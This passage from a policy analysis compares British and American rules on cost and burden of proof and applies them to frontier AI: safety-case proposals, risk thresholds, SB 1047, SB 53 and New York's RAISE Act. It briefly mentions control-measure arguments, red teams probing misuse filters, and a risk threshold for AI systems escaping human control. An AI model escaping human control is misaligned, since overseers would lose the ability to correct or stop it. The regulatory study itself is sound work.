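Feasibility still limited what OSHA could demand. OSHA had turned down a union's proposal for 100 micrograms because the mills lacked the technology to achieve it. It had also considered whether the industry could afford the rule, which it expected to cost $656.5 million, and concluded that some marginal employers might close but the industry as a whole would survive. The Court let that finding stand. Brennan suggested that the words "reasonably necessary" might also prevent OSHA from insisting on five respirators if one protected a worker just as well.

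The ruling depended on the word "feasible". Brennan noted that Congress had used "unreasonable risk" in other statutes, with an explanation in the legislative history, to call for a general balancing of costs and benefits. An AI law that required a regulator to prevent unreasonable risks could therefore give cost much more weight than one that required the regulator to reduce risks as far as feasible.

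### How does this compare with gross disproportion?

The toxic-materials standard is stricter than Britain's on cost, but the regulator must do more work before the standard applies. Suppose Congress gave an AI regulator the same powers to protect the public that OSHA has to protect workers from toxic materials, and the regulator wanted developers to install the £20 million misuse filter. If the filter would avert only £2 million of expected harm, a British developer could leave it out. The American regulator could still require it if the risk was significant and the industry could afford it, because the regulator would not have to weigh the filter's cost against the harm averted.

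If the filter would avert £30 million of harm, a British developer would have to install it without waiting for a regulator to tell it to, and justify itself in court if it did not. Under the American standard-setting power, a developer would have no duty to install that particular filter until the regulator had proved its case and issued a rule.

Justice Powell would have brought American law closer to the British test. In the Benzene case, he wrote that a standard is neither reasonably necessary nor feasible if its cost is "wholly disproportionate" to the expected benefits. No other justice joined his opinion, and he took no part in the cotton dust case.

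The two countries also treat a company's finances differently. HSE ignores whether the duty holder can afford a precaution. OSHA may impose a rule that puts some weaker firms out of business, but not one that would threaten the whole industry. That distinction would be harder to apply to frontier AI, which has so few developers that the closure of one could be a substantial loss to the industry.

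### When the applicant must show safety

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company's application must include full reports of its investigations into whether the drug is safe and effective. In *Edison Pharmaceutical Company Inc v. Food and Drug Administration*, an appeals court held that the drug's sponsor has the burden of demonstrating both.

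The FDA can therefore refuse a drug without proving that it is dangerous. The grounds for refusal quoted in *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration* include inadequate tests, test results that "do not show that such drug is safe", and too little information to decide. But the applicant has to show safety only under the conditions of use described in the proposed labelling.

Pesticide manufacturers have a similar burden, and it continues after the product is on sale. When Velsicol challenged the suspension of some of its pesticides, the D.C. Circuit (1976), a federal appeals court, held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did not have to prove them unsafe, and that the burden of establishing safety is "at all times on the applicant and registrant". Whoever wants the suspension must first present a case for it, which resembles an evidential burden, but the manufacturer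 has the burden of persuasion. Stevens cited this decision in the Benzene case as an example of Congress deliberately reversing the normal rule. The EPA's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Burden of persuasion in determinations under this part* (1985), likewise puts that burden on those who want a pesticide registered or kept on the register.

The manufacturer must show that the pesticide poses no unreasonable risk to people or the environment, taking into account the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using it, so it can succeed even if the product does some harm. This is almost the reverse of the cotton dust rule, under which the government had the burden of proof but did not have to balance costs and benefits.

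New industrial chemicals are a partial exception. A manufacturer must notify EPA before it starts production. Until 2016, EPA could let the review period run out without reaching a conclusion about the chemical's safety. Congress then required EPA to make a finding on every new chemical. The Environmental Defense Fund welcomed the first such decisions in July 2016 and noted that EPA generally had 90 days for each review (EDF 2016).

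If EPA finds that a chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company can start production at once, according to JD Supra's *TSCA Reform*. Unlike the pesticide law, this law requires EPA to judge the risk without considering cost. If EPA finds that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or that it has too little information to tell, it must restrict the chemical, require testing or do both, according to the campaign group SCHF. The law does not formally require the company to prove safety, because EPA makes the finding, but a company that supplies too little evidence cannot expect unrestricted approval.

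### What would a federal AI regulator have to prove?

Whether the regulator had to prove the danger would depend mainly on whether Congress gave it powers like OSHA's or the FDA's. The difference would matter most when nobody had good evidence. A regulator with OSHA's powers could not impose a rule until it had shown a significant risk, while one with the FDA's could refuse permission because the developer's tests were inadequate.

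Marshall's objection would be even stronger for catastrophic AI risks than it was for benzene. OSHA could at least study people who had died after heavy exposure and argue about what happened at lower levels, but no one can do the same for an AI catastrophe that has never occurred. A regulator could still use laboratory tests of dangerous capabilities, smaller incidents and expert opinion, since the Benzene plurality allowed cautious assumptions with reputable scientific support. But the regulator could not presume that every frontier model was dangerous and leave developers to prove otherwise, unless Congress had given it that power.

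In the Benzene case, the plurality treated Congress's silence as a decision to leave the burden of proof on the agency. Anyone drafting a federal AI bill who wants developers to bear that burden would therefore need to write it into the text.

The drafter would also have to say what the developer must show. Drug law requires proof only for the uses on the label, but people use a general-purpose model for thousands of purposes its developer did not choose. A bill could require proof that a model is safe against listed dangers, such as help with attacks on power grids, or under specified conditions of release. If it required proof that a model posed no risk, developers would have the same impossible task that OSHA gave the benzene industry.

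Clear wording in statutes has mattered more since June 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. For 40 years, under a doctrine called Chevron deference, federal courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If an AI law required "reasonable" safeguards without saying how to treat cost, the regulator could no longer count on a court to accept its interpretation.

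Commentators disagree about how much this will hamper AI regulation. New Lines Institute's *How the U.S. Should Regulate AI After the End of Chevron Deference* calls the effect on agencies significant and urgent. VentureBeat's *AI regulation in peril* points out that agencies hire people who understand AI, while the courts lack that expertise. It quotes the institute's warning that agencies will have to justify every regulation to an audience unfamiliar with the field.

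That warning goes too far, because Chevron deference only ever covered the meaning of ambiguous statutes. *After Chevron* (Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, 2024) makes this point and cautions against overstating the decision's importance. A regulator's findings of fact are a separate matter. Under the 1970 Act, for example, a court must accept OSHA's findings if substantial evidence supports them, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. An AI law could include the same test, so that judges would not have to decide for themselves how dangerous a model was.

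*What Overruling Chevron Means for AI* also expects the effects to take years to appear and perhaps to be smaller than some predict, noting that the Supreme Court had not used Chevron deference to decide a case since 2016. The Benzene and cotton dust cases were decided before the doctrine began in 1984, and the Benzene plurality expressly declined to defer to OSHA's interpretation of the Act. A new AI regulator would therefore be in much the same position as OSHA in 1980.

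Congress can reduce the uncertainty by expressly authorizing an agency to decide particular questions, as the law firm McCarter & English notes. It could, for instance, let the regulator define which capabilities count as dangerous. But a very broad grant of power might be challenged as unconstitutional. Justice Rehnquist, the fifth vote against the benzene limit, thought Congress had unconstitutionally left OSHA to choose between saving lives and sparing industry the cost. None of the other justices went that far, but the plurality cited the same concern as a reason to read OSHA's powers narrowly. A bill that told an AI regulator only to make models safe "to the extent feasible" could meet the same objection.

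*Loper Bright* does not bind state courts when they interpret state laws. Some states still require their judges to defer to state agencies, according to the employment law firm Littler, so a state AI regulator could have more freedom to interpret its own statute than a federal regulator would.

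## What have AI governance researchers proposed?

Since 2023, researchers have proposed various ways for frontier AI developers to show that their models are safe enough. Most would have the developer make its case to a regulator or another evaluator. Few recommend the British ALARP standard. The proposals differ in what standard the developer must meet, who must show that the developer has met it, to whom, and what happens if the developer fails.

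### From assessing risk to showing safety

In 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, one of the first detailed proposals. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and are hard to stop from spreading, and that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a released model. They wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce the standards, possibly through licensing. Under their initial standards, a developer would assess risks before release, let outside experts examine the model, use the results to decide on release, and keep monitoring afterwards. They did not set an acceptable level of risk, so a developer could follow all these steps without knowing how far it had to reduce the risk.

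*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls requirements to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable too vague, and makes the same criticism of a California bill's "positive safety determination". It proposes that a developer write a safety case showing that the chance of a catastrophe during a defined period of use is below a threshold, for example 0.1%. A catastrophe might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

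They describe four arguments a developer could make: that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it from causing one, that it reliably behaves well despite being capable of harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The misuse filter from the earlier example would belong in a control argument. A "red team" playing the attacker would look for ways around the filter, and the developer would have to show that users could not succeed with any of them.

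An evaluator, such as a regulator or an industry committee, would assess the developer's safety case. Auditors would keep checking the case after release and revoke the certification if new evidence undermined it. Clymer and colleagues also want evaluators to review a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, and compare this to putting the system on trial.

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues made the clearest call to move the burden in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science* in 2024. They argued that frontier developers should carry the "burden of proof" for showing that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits, because tests can easily miss problems and governments may not acquire enough expertise in time. Governments would set those limits, have experts examine the safety cases, and hold developers liable if their safety claims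 turned out to be false. Bengio and colleagues thought that people who disagree about how powerful AI will become could still support this, because it would be easier to show that a limited system is safe. The burden they proposed is closer to a drug company's than to the one in section 40, because they did not propose a criminal offence with a defence for the accused to prove.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) developed the same idea for regulators in *Affirmative safety*. A regulator would list the categories of risk and set a threshold for each, and developers would have to present evidence that their activities keep every risk below its threshold. The evidence could come from the model's outputs, internal workings or training process, and from the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. Wasil and colleagues say little about penalties, but they would like a regulator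 to apply a principle from the US standards agency NIST that development and deployment should stop while a risk is unacceptable.

They also write that the developer or manufacturer has the burden of proof in high-risk industries with mature risk management. That is true of new drugs but too broad as a general rule. In the Benzene case, a US Supreme Court plurality left the burden on the workplace safety regulator, even though benzene was a known carcinogen.

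### How low is low enough?

These papers give only illustrative thresholds, which differ widely. Clymer and colleagues use 1 in 1,000 for a catastrophe during the period of use. Wasil and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, use 1 in 100,000 for AI systems escaping human control. Buhl and colleagues use 1 in 10 million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people.

Established industries have no single standard for acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

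A risk threshold also needs a time period, but the table of example thresholds in *Affirmative safety* gives none. A 1-in-100,000 risk taken every day adds up to about 1 in 270 over a year.

The total risk allowed also depends on the number of risk categories. Wasil and colleagues list eight, with thresholds from 1 in 1,000 for an economic shock to 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons. For a developer just below all eight thresholds, the chance of at least one of these harms could be up to about 1 in 450. Koessler and colleagues point out that thresholds should be stricter when each covers fewer scenarios. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast. When the regulator combined them, it set the new limit at 100 in a million, close to the sum of the old ones.

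Rules that set a limit on risk would also need to set a standard of proof. If the limit were 0.1%, an evaluator might think it only 60% likely that a developer's risk was below it, and the rules would have to specify whether that was enough. Buhl and colleagues would have the developer explain how confident it is in each claim, which would help the evaluator but would not establish how much confidence is required.

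Koessler and colleagues worry that a company will produce a low risk estimate if it knows that a high one would block a release. One of their remedies is to split the estimate between assessors. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much the model helps with acquiring a pathogen and another how much it helps with releasing it, so that neither controls the final figure. Because capabilities are easier to test than risks, they want companies, for now, to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, which specify what a model must be able to do before extra safeguards become necessary.

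### What a threshold leaves undone

Under a fixed threshold, a developer may release a model once its risk is at or below the threshold. A duty to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) requires the developer to adopt every available measure, however low the risk already is, except those whose cost exceeds a certain multiple of their benefit.

Suppose there is a 40-in-10,000 chance that someone will use a model to carry out a £10 billion attack on a power grid. A filter costing £20 million would lower the chance to 10 in 10,000, averting £30 million of expected harm. With a disproportion factor of 3, the filter is reasonably practicable. Suppose also that no other measure is reasonably practicable, including cancelling the release.

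| Rule | Threshold of 50 in 10,000 | Threshold of 5 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold only | Release without the filter | No release |
| ALARP only | Release with the filter | Release with the filter |
| Both | Release with the filter | No release |

Under the looser threshold, the developer can ignore a filter that is well worth its cost. If the regulator sets the stricter one, it considers the model too dangerous even with the filter, but ALARP alone would let the developer release it. A legislature could therefore adopt both rules, requiring developers to meet the threshold and to make any further risk reductions that are reasonably practicable.

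A threshold and an ALARP duty also differ when new safety measures become available. Suppose a year later someone invents an extra filter that costs £1 million and would avert another £2 million of expected harm. A threshold would not require a developer already below it to install the filter, but an ALARP duty would, because the filter costs less than three times its benefit, or £6 million.

Many industries combine the two, as HSE does with its three bands. Koessler and colleagues present ALARP as one option for the middle band but do not specifically recommend it for AI. They note that it may encourage continuous risk reduction, and that critics call it vague and say it causes excessive caution and stifles innovation.

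ALARP can be easier to apply when nobody can estimate the total risk. If a developer knows that one filter blocks twice as many dangerous requests as another at the same price, it can choose the better one without knowing how likely an attack is. But it still needs some estimate of the danger to decide whether an expensive filter is worth having, and a regulator needs one to decide whether the model is too dangerous to release.

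*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) made the fullest early case for a reasonableness test. The European Commission's draft required providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or policing, to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this unworkable because a provider can always add one more safeguard. They pointed to medical devices, where the Commission had objected in 2010 to a standard that allowed manufacturers to reduce risks only "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Some consultants then told manufacturers to put any analysis of costs in a separate document, so the strict wording hid the trade-offs without ending them. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which referred to reasonableness, and suggested ALARP as a "third way" because it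 takes cost into account while favouring precaution. The final Act instead requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible". The paper did not discuss who should have the burden of proof.

### The burden of finding safeguards

Buhl and colleagues use the word "burden" in another sense. They ask when a regulator should set specific safety rules and when it should let developers choose their own methods and defend them in a safety case. They list six conditions that favour safety cases:

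- Experts cannot say with confidence which precise actions would make the risk acceptable.
- Rules are slow to change once a regulator has made them.
- Developers have much better information and expertise than the regulator.
- The activity is highly risky.
- The requirement covers only a few developers.
- Those developers can afford the cost of compliance.

Buhl and colleagues give the third condition as their reason for placing "the burden on developers to identify adequate safety practices". Developers would have to work out what to do, as under any goal-setting duty, but this is separate from the burden of proof in section 40. The reasoning resembles the Court of Appeal's in *Davies*, which also relied on the duty holder's superior knowledge, but Buhl and colleagues don't apply it to a criminal trial.

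They judged that most of the conditions were likely to hold for frontier AI. They were less certain of one, that the risk is high, because experts disagree about how dangerous the systems are. They also accepted that regulators must judge each safety case individually, which makes decisions less consistent and may leave more room for favouritism. They would therefore let regulators add specific rules where the risks are better understood.

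In the industries they describe, such as nuclear power, a company whose safety case fails does not get a licence. They note that a regulator could also use a safety case after an incident to decide whether a developer had been negligent.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) relies on negligence more directly. It applies the American duty of care, and treats documented testing and a plan for halting unacceptably risky systems as accepted practice for developers. A company without such a plan would be liable for any resulting damage. By this argument, many developers may already be in breach, unless they have unpublished plans. The weak point is that the practice comes from NIST guidance, which Wasil and colleagues emphasise is voluntary. A court could treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful developer does, but would not have to treat every departure as negligence. The claimant would also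 normally have to prove the breach.

### Why it matters when the developer starts

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise much of this work from the perspective of safety engineering. They argue that AI researchers have taken the term "safety case" from industries such as aerospace without adopting enough of the method. Engineers in those industries build the case from the start of design until the system is retired, whereas many AI safety cases are mainly meant to show, just before release, that testers have not found a serious problem. Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence.

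AI researchers' main reason for expecting safety cases to work is that other dangerous industries use them, and they also lose that reason if they leave out the methods. The criticism fits Clymer and colleagues better than Buhl and colleagues. Clymer and colleagues say they focus on deployment decisions, while Buhl and colleagues describe a safety case as a living document that should shape the system's design. Feakins and colleagues think Buhl and colleagues treat this too briefly.

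Timing matters a great deal for an ALARP duty because it changes the cost of a precaution. Suppose that removing dangerous material from the training data would cost £1 million before training. Afterwards, the developer would have to retrain the model for £200 million. If the removal would avert £10 million of expected harm and the disproportion factor is 3, it is reasonably practicable before training but not afterwards. A developer that first considered the removal just before release could therefore reject a precaution it should have taken a year earlier.

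Safety engineers usually prefer such early measures. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain that the first step is normally to make the design inherently safer, the second is to add guards, and the last is to rely on warnings and instructions. They caution that this order may not transfer neatly to AI. Filtering training data is costly and prone to error, and it seems to remove complex scientific knowledge better than simpler tendencies such as toxicity.

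Feakins and colleagues also object to the "risk case". They say that the UK Ministry of Defence has considered and rejected the method, and that its inventors meant it to replace the safety case rather than accompany it. But they warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that merely confirms what the developer wants to hear. Despite their objections to the risk case, a reviewer assigned to argue that the system is dangerous might help to prevent this.

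They then apply ALARP to catastrophic risks. Human extinction seems infinitely severe, so even a negligible chance that a model will cause it seems to make the risk infinite. They suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty, because a developer may release a system once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

If the harm is infinite, however, the formula makes B infinite for any safeguard that lowers the chance of extinction at all, and no finite cost can exceed F × B. The developer would have to adopt every such safeguard, including not releasing the model. ALARP gives a usable answer only if someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe, as HSE does for individual deaths, or if developers can rely on accepted good practice without doing the calculation.

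In their account, a "risk owner" or duty holder decides whether to accept the remaining risk. They do not propose a statutory duty or say who should have the burden of proof. British employers also make that decision first, but a court can later rule that they were wrong.

### Capability thresholds and marginal risk

Ziosi and colleagues compare frontier developers' practices with those of older industries, which use criteria such as ALARP or limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. Reaching a threshold shows that a model could help to cause harm, but the threshold often leaves out how likely the harm is, which also depends on who wants to cause it and how well defended the targets are. Without a specific accident in mind, it is harder to justify a particular safeguard or decide how strong it should be.

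Developers also apply the thresholds differently. When a model crosses one, some developers must withhold the model or stop developing it, while others must add further safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers often leave no safety margin for flawed tests, weak safeguards or later improvements in the model's abilities. In other safety-critical fields, by contrast, companies often justify releasing a product partly by showing that the risk could not reasonably be reduced further.

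Many developers also measure "marginal risk", the risk a model adds compared with a baseline. The baseline might be human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's previous model or a competitor's model. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model looks safe or dangerous.

Ziosi and colleagues warn that comparing a new model's risk with that of the best model already available can let the total risk rise unnoticed. Suppose each new model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Each increase looks small, but after 20 releases the chance has risen by about 20 in 10,000. Koessler and colleagues are more favourable to the measure and think it usually suits risks that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. But they warn that each company may behave recklessly because it expects its competitors to do so.

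An ALARP duty would not automatically avoid this problem. Any developer could argue that its filter would avert almost no harm, because an attacker would use a competitor's unfiltered model instead. If a court accepted that argument, the filter's benefit, B, would be close to zero and the developer could leave the filter out.

### Does any proposal combine ALARP with a reverse burden?

The table applies the four points to all ten papers. *Open Problems* deliberately proposes no solutions.

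| Proposal | Standard | Who must show it | To whom | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Safety standards, starting with risk assessment | Developer | Regulator, with outside scrutiny | Enforcement, possibly through licensing |
| Fraser and Bello y Villarino | Reasonableness, with ALARP as an option | Provider of a high-risk system | Usually itself, through self-certification | Not specified |
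| Clymer and colleagues | Chance of catastrophe below a threshold | Developer | Regulator or industry committee | No certification, or loss of it |
| Bengio and colleagues | Risk within limits set by government | Developer | Government | Liability if safety claims prove false |
| Wasil and colleagues | Each risk below the regulator's threshold | Developer | Regulator | Work stops until the risk is acceptable; no penalty specified |
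| Koessler and colleagues | Risk thresholds that inform capability thresholds | Developer | Its own board or a regulator | More safeguards or tests, or a veto |
| Buhl and colleagues | Safety objectives, such as a limit on risk | Developer | Its own managers or a regulator | No release or licence, or liability |
| *Catastrophic Liability* | Duty of care in negligence | Normally the claimant | Court | Damages |
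| Feakins and colleagues | ALARP, within a safety case covering the system's whole life | Developer | Its own risk owner and outside reviewers | Not specified |
| Ziosi and colleagues | None proposed | None proposed | None proposed | None proposed |

None of the ten proposes both an ALARP duty and a statutory reverse burden, which would require an accused developer to prove that it met the duty. Bengio and colleagues come closest on the burden, but their standard is a limit on risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino support ALARP, as do Feakins and colleagues, but neither group proposes reversing the burden.

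These ten papers are a small sample, and several share authors, so they are not ten independent views. They show only that the combination is absent from some of the main research proposals. It could still appear in a law journal article, a campaign group's draft bill or a response to a government consultation.

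## What happened when legislators asked AI developers to show safety?

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to decide, before training a very large model, whether they could rule out dangerous capabilities. By the time the legislature passed the bill in August, a developer's main duty was to take reasonable care, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require large developers to publish a safety framework and, at least in California and New York, to follow it.

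### How the wording of SB 1047 changed

| Version (2024) | What the developer had to do | Where it had to answer for this |
|---|---|---|
| February | Reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, or take on a list of safety duties | Certification to a new state office, under penalty of perjury |
| 5 June | Give reasonable assurance that there was no hazardous capability, or take on the safety duties | As before |
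| Committee amendments, June | Give reasonable assurance that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Annual certification to the same office, with compulsory audits from 2028 |
| August, as passed | Take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm | Annual statement to the Attorney General, with yearly audits from 2026 |

The first text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others of similar ability. A developer could make a "positive safety determination" if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it could help cause certain disasters that would be significantly harder to cause without such a model.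 These disasters included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

The £10 billion attack on a power grid in the earlier example would easily qualify. But the misuse filter would not have helped the developer make a positive determination, because the developer had to allow for later changes to the model, including the removal of its safeguards. The developer therefore needed evidence that the model could not help with such an attack even without the filter.

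The developer also had to reach this view before training, when there was no model to test. The bill's one shortcut allowed a developer to make the determination if its model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, or than one that already had a positive determination.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and adopt a written safety and security protocol, among other duties. It also could not train or release the model while there was still an unreasonable risk of critical harm (one of the listed disasters). A positive determination therefore exempted the developer from the other duties. In April the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), as the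 bill was now called, renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and made it optional.

The developer had to certify its determination to a new Frontier Model Division, but did not need the division's approval. To act against a developer suspected of breaking the law, the Attorney General had to sue. The bill had no clause reversing the burden of proof, so the state would normally have had to show that a breach was more likely than not.

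The state could do that by showing that the determination was unreasonable because the developer had overlooked a reasonably foreseeable risk. A risk counted as foreseeable if any developer of a comparable model had identified it by the time of release. That is stricter than *Baker*, in which only the companies that knew of the danger had to act early.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

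On 5 June the California Legislature lowered the standard, requiring a developer to give "reasonable assurance" that its model lacked hazardous capabilities. The bill's only definition was that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Mozilla (2024), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, called that definition open-ended and wanted lawmakers to specify what they required. The June text also excused a developer that claimed the exemption by honest mistake, provided it reported the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements.

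The California Chamber of Commerce objected that developers had to decide whether a model qualified for the exemption before training it, when they could not yet test it. The Chamber concluded that the bill would prevent companies from training frontier models at all. This was an overstatement, because a developer could train a model without the exemption if it accepted the other duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) agreed that the timing was confusing, but its remedy was to abolish the exemption and require every developer of a covered model to assess the model's risks.

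The committee also replaced the test of a model's capability with a test of its risk. A developer now needed reasonable assurance that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so a misuse filter could help it comply. The committee also changed the duty to "refrain" from a dangerous release into an outright prohibition, because it had checked a dictionary and decided that "refrain" arguably required a developer only to try its best.

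Meta, Microsoft and Google sent lawmakers long letters about the bill, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reported that Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, objected to a mandate to meet "standards that don't exist". This objection applies less to the British duty, which holds even where no good practice exists, though a developer would then need a usable estimate of the risk.

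Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also thought the science was immature, but it proposed a different bill rather than no bill. In a July letter to the chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could seek large penalties from a developer whose protocol did not give reasonable assurance, even if its model had harmed nobody. It added that state officials might be wrong about which precautions worked. Anthropic's own safety policy was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had exposed many ambiguities.

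Under Anthropic's plan, each company would write its own protocol. Before a catastrophe, the state would act only if a company failed to publish or implement its protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, the quality of the protocol would help determine whether the developer had taken "reasonable care". A developer could share liability even if the catastrophe was an attack carried out by someone else. Anthropic contrasted this with the position of a laptop maker, whom nobody would blame if a terrorist used its product. A laptop maker cannot realistically prevent that misuse, but a developer can in principle train a model to refuse.

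Wiener accepted much of this in August. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The amendments changed "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" throughout, on the grounds that models can behave unexpectedly and developers cannot foresee every harm. They also removed the Frontier Model Division and the penalty of perjury, and limited civil penalties against developers to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk of it.

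Six days later Anthropic (2024) told Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It was still uneasy that the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred, and that auditors would have to assess whether a developer had taken reasonable care.

### What would the state have had to prove?

The August wording required reasonable care, which concerns the developer's conduct, rather than reasonable assurance, which concerns the model. A developer that took every sensible precaution would therefore have met its duty, even if it could not give assurance that its model was safe.

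The bill that the California Legislature passed also prohibited commercial or public use of a model, however careful its developer had been, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. This worked like HSE's ceiling on tolerable risk, but with no numerical limit.

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered:

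- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks.

None of these was conclusive. The comparison with other developers could have helped a careless company if the others were careless too, although the bill also required developers to consider guidance from standards bodies.

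The bill did not mention gross disproportion. American courts often judge reasonable care by weighing the burden of a precaution against the harm it should prevent, much as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Under that approach, a developer could leave out the £20 million filter if it would avert £10 million of expected harm, whereas the British test, with a disproportion factor of 3, would require it.

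Under SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to prove the breach, but only to the civil standard, which gives almost the same results as the reverse burden in section 40 of the British Act. Unlike the British Act, SB 1047 did not allow prison sentences for a breach of the duty.

The bill would also have given the state much of the evidence it needed. A developer would have had to record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, hire an independent auditor every year, and show the Attorney General the unredacted protocol and audit report on request. The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30%. Since the bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train, the cap for a first violation would usually have exceeded $10 million.

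### Why did Newsom veto the bill?

OpenAI (2024) still opposed the bill after the August amendments. It argued that dangers such as biological weapons were matters of national security, which federal agencies were better equipped to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI did mention the safety protocols and a proposed Board of Frontier Models, but it objected to a state overseeing them and did not argue that reasonable care was too high a standard.

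Others objected to the bill more broadly. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, had written earlier in August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly that the amendments had added flexibility and clarity, but that the bill's structure still had substantial problems.

Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected mainly to selecting models by their cost and computing power. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He wanted rules based on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions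 of a large system. This last criticism was only partly fair, because although the bill covered large models whatever their use, its safety duties were about catastrophic harm and not everyday errors.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He did not criticise the reasonable care standard, the prohibition on dangerous releases, or the rules on who had to prove what. The veto is therefore weak evidence that a governor would reject a duty to reduce risk if the bill selected models differently.

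### What three states enacted instead

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025. Its stricter rules apply to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). These developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outside parties and protect their models' weights. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

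SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk. The developer writes its own standard, and the state can then enforce it. Suppose the developer promises the £20 million misuse filter in its framework. Leaving out the filter is then a violation even if it would avert only £2 million of expected harm, and the state needs to prove only the promise and the omission. If the developer makes no such promise, it can leave out the filter even if the filter would avert £30 million of expected harm. Under an ALARP duty with a disproportion factor of 3, the developer could leave out the filter in the first case but would have to include it in the second.

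A developer therefore has some reason to promise little. Anthropic had warned Newsom in 2024 that if the law required only transparency, companies could announce very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives as well, such as greater liability for catastrophes.

The New York legislature at first went further. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, passed in 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". But Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations with a near copy of SB 53, which legislators strengthened somewhat, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

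Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature that it would amend the text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that they removed the prohibition on deployment and a requirement for annual independent audits.

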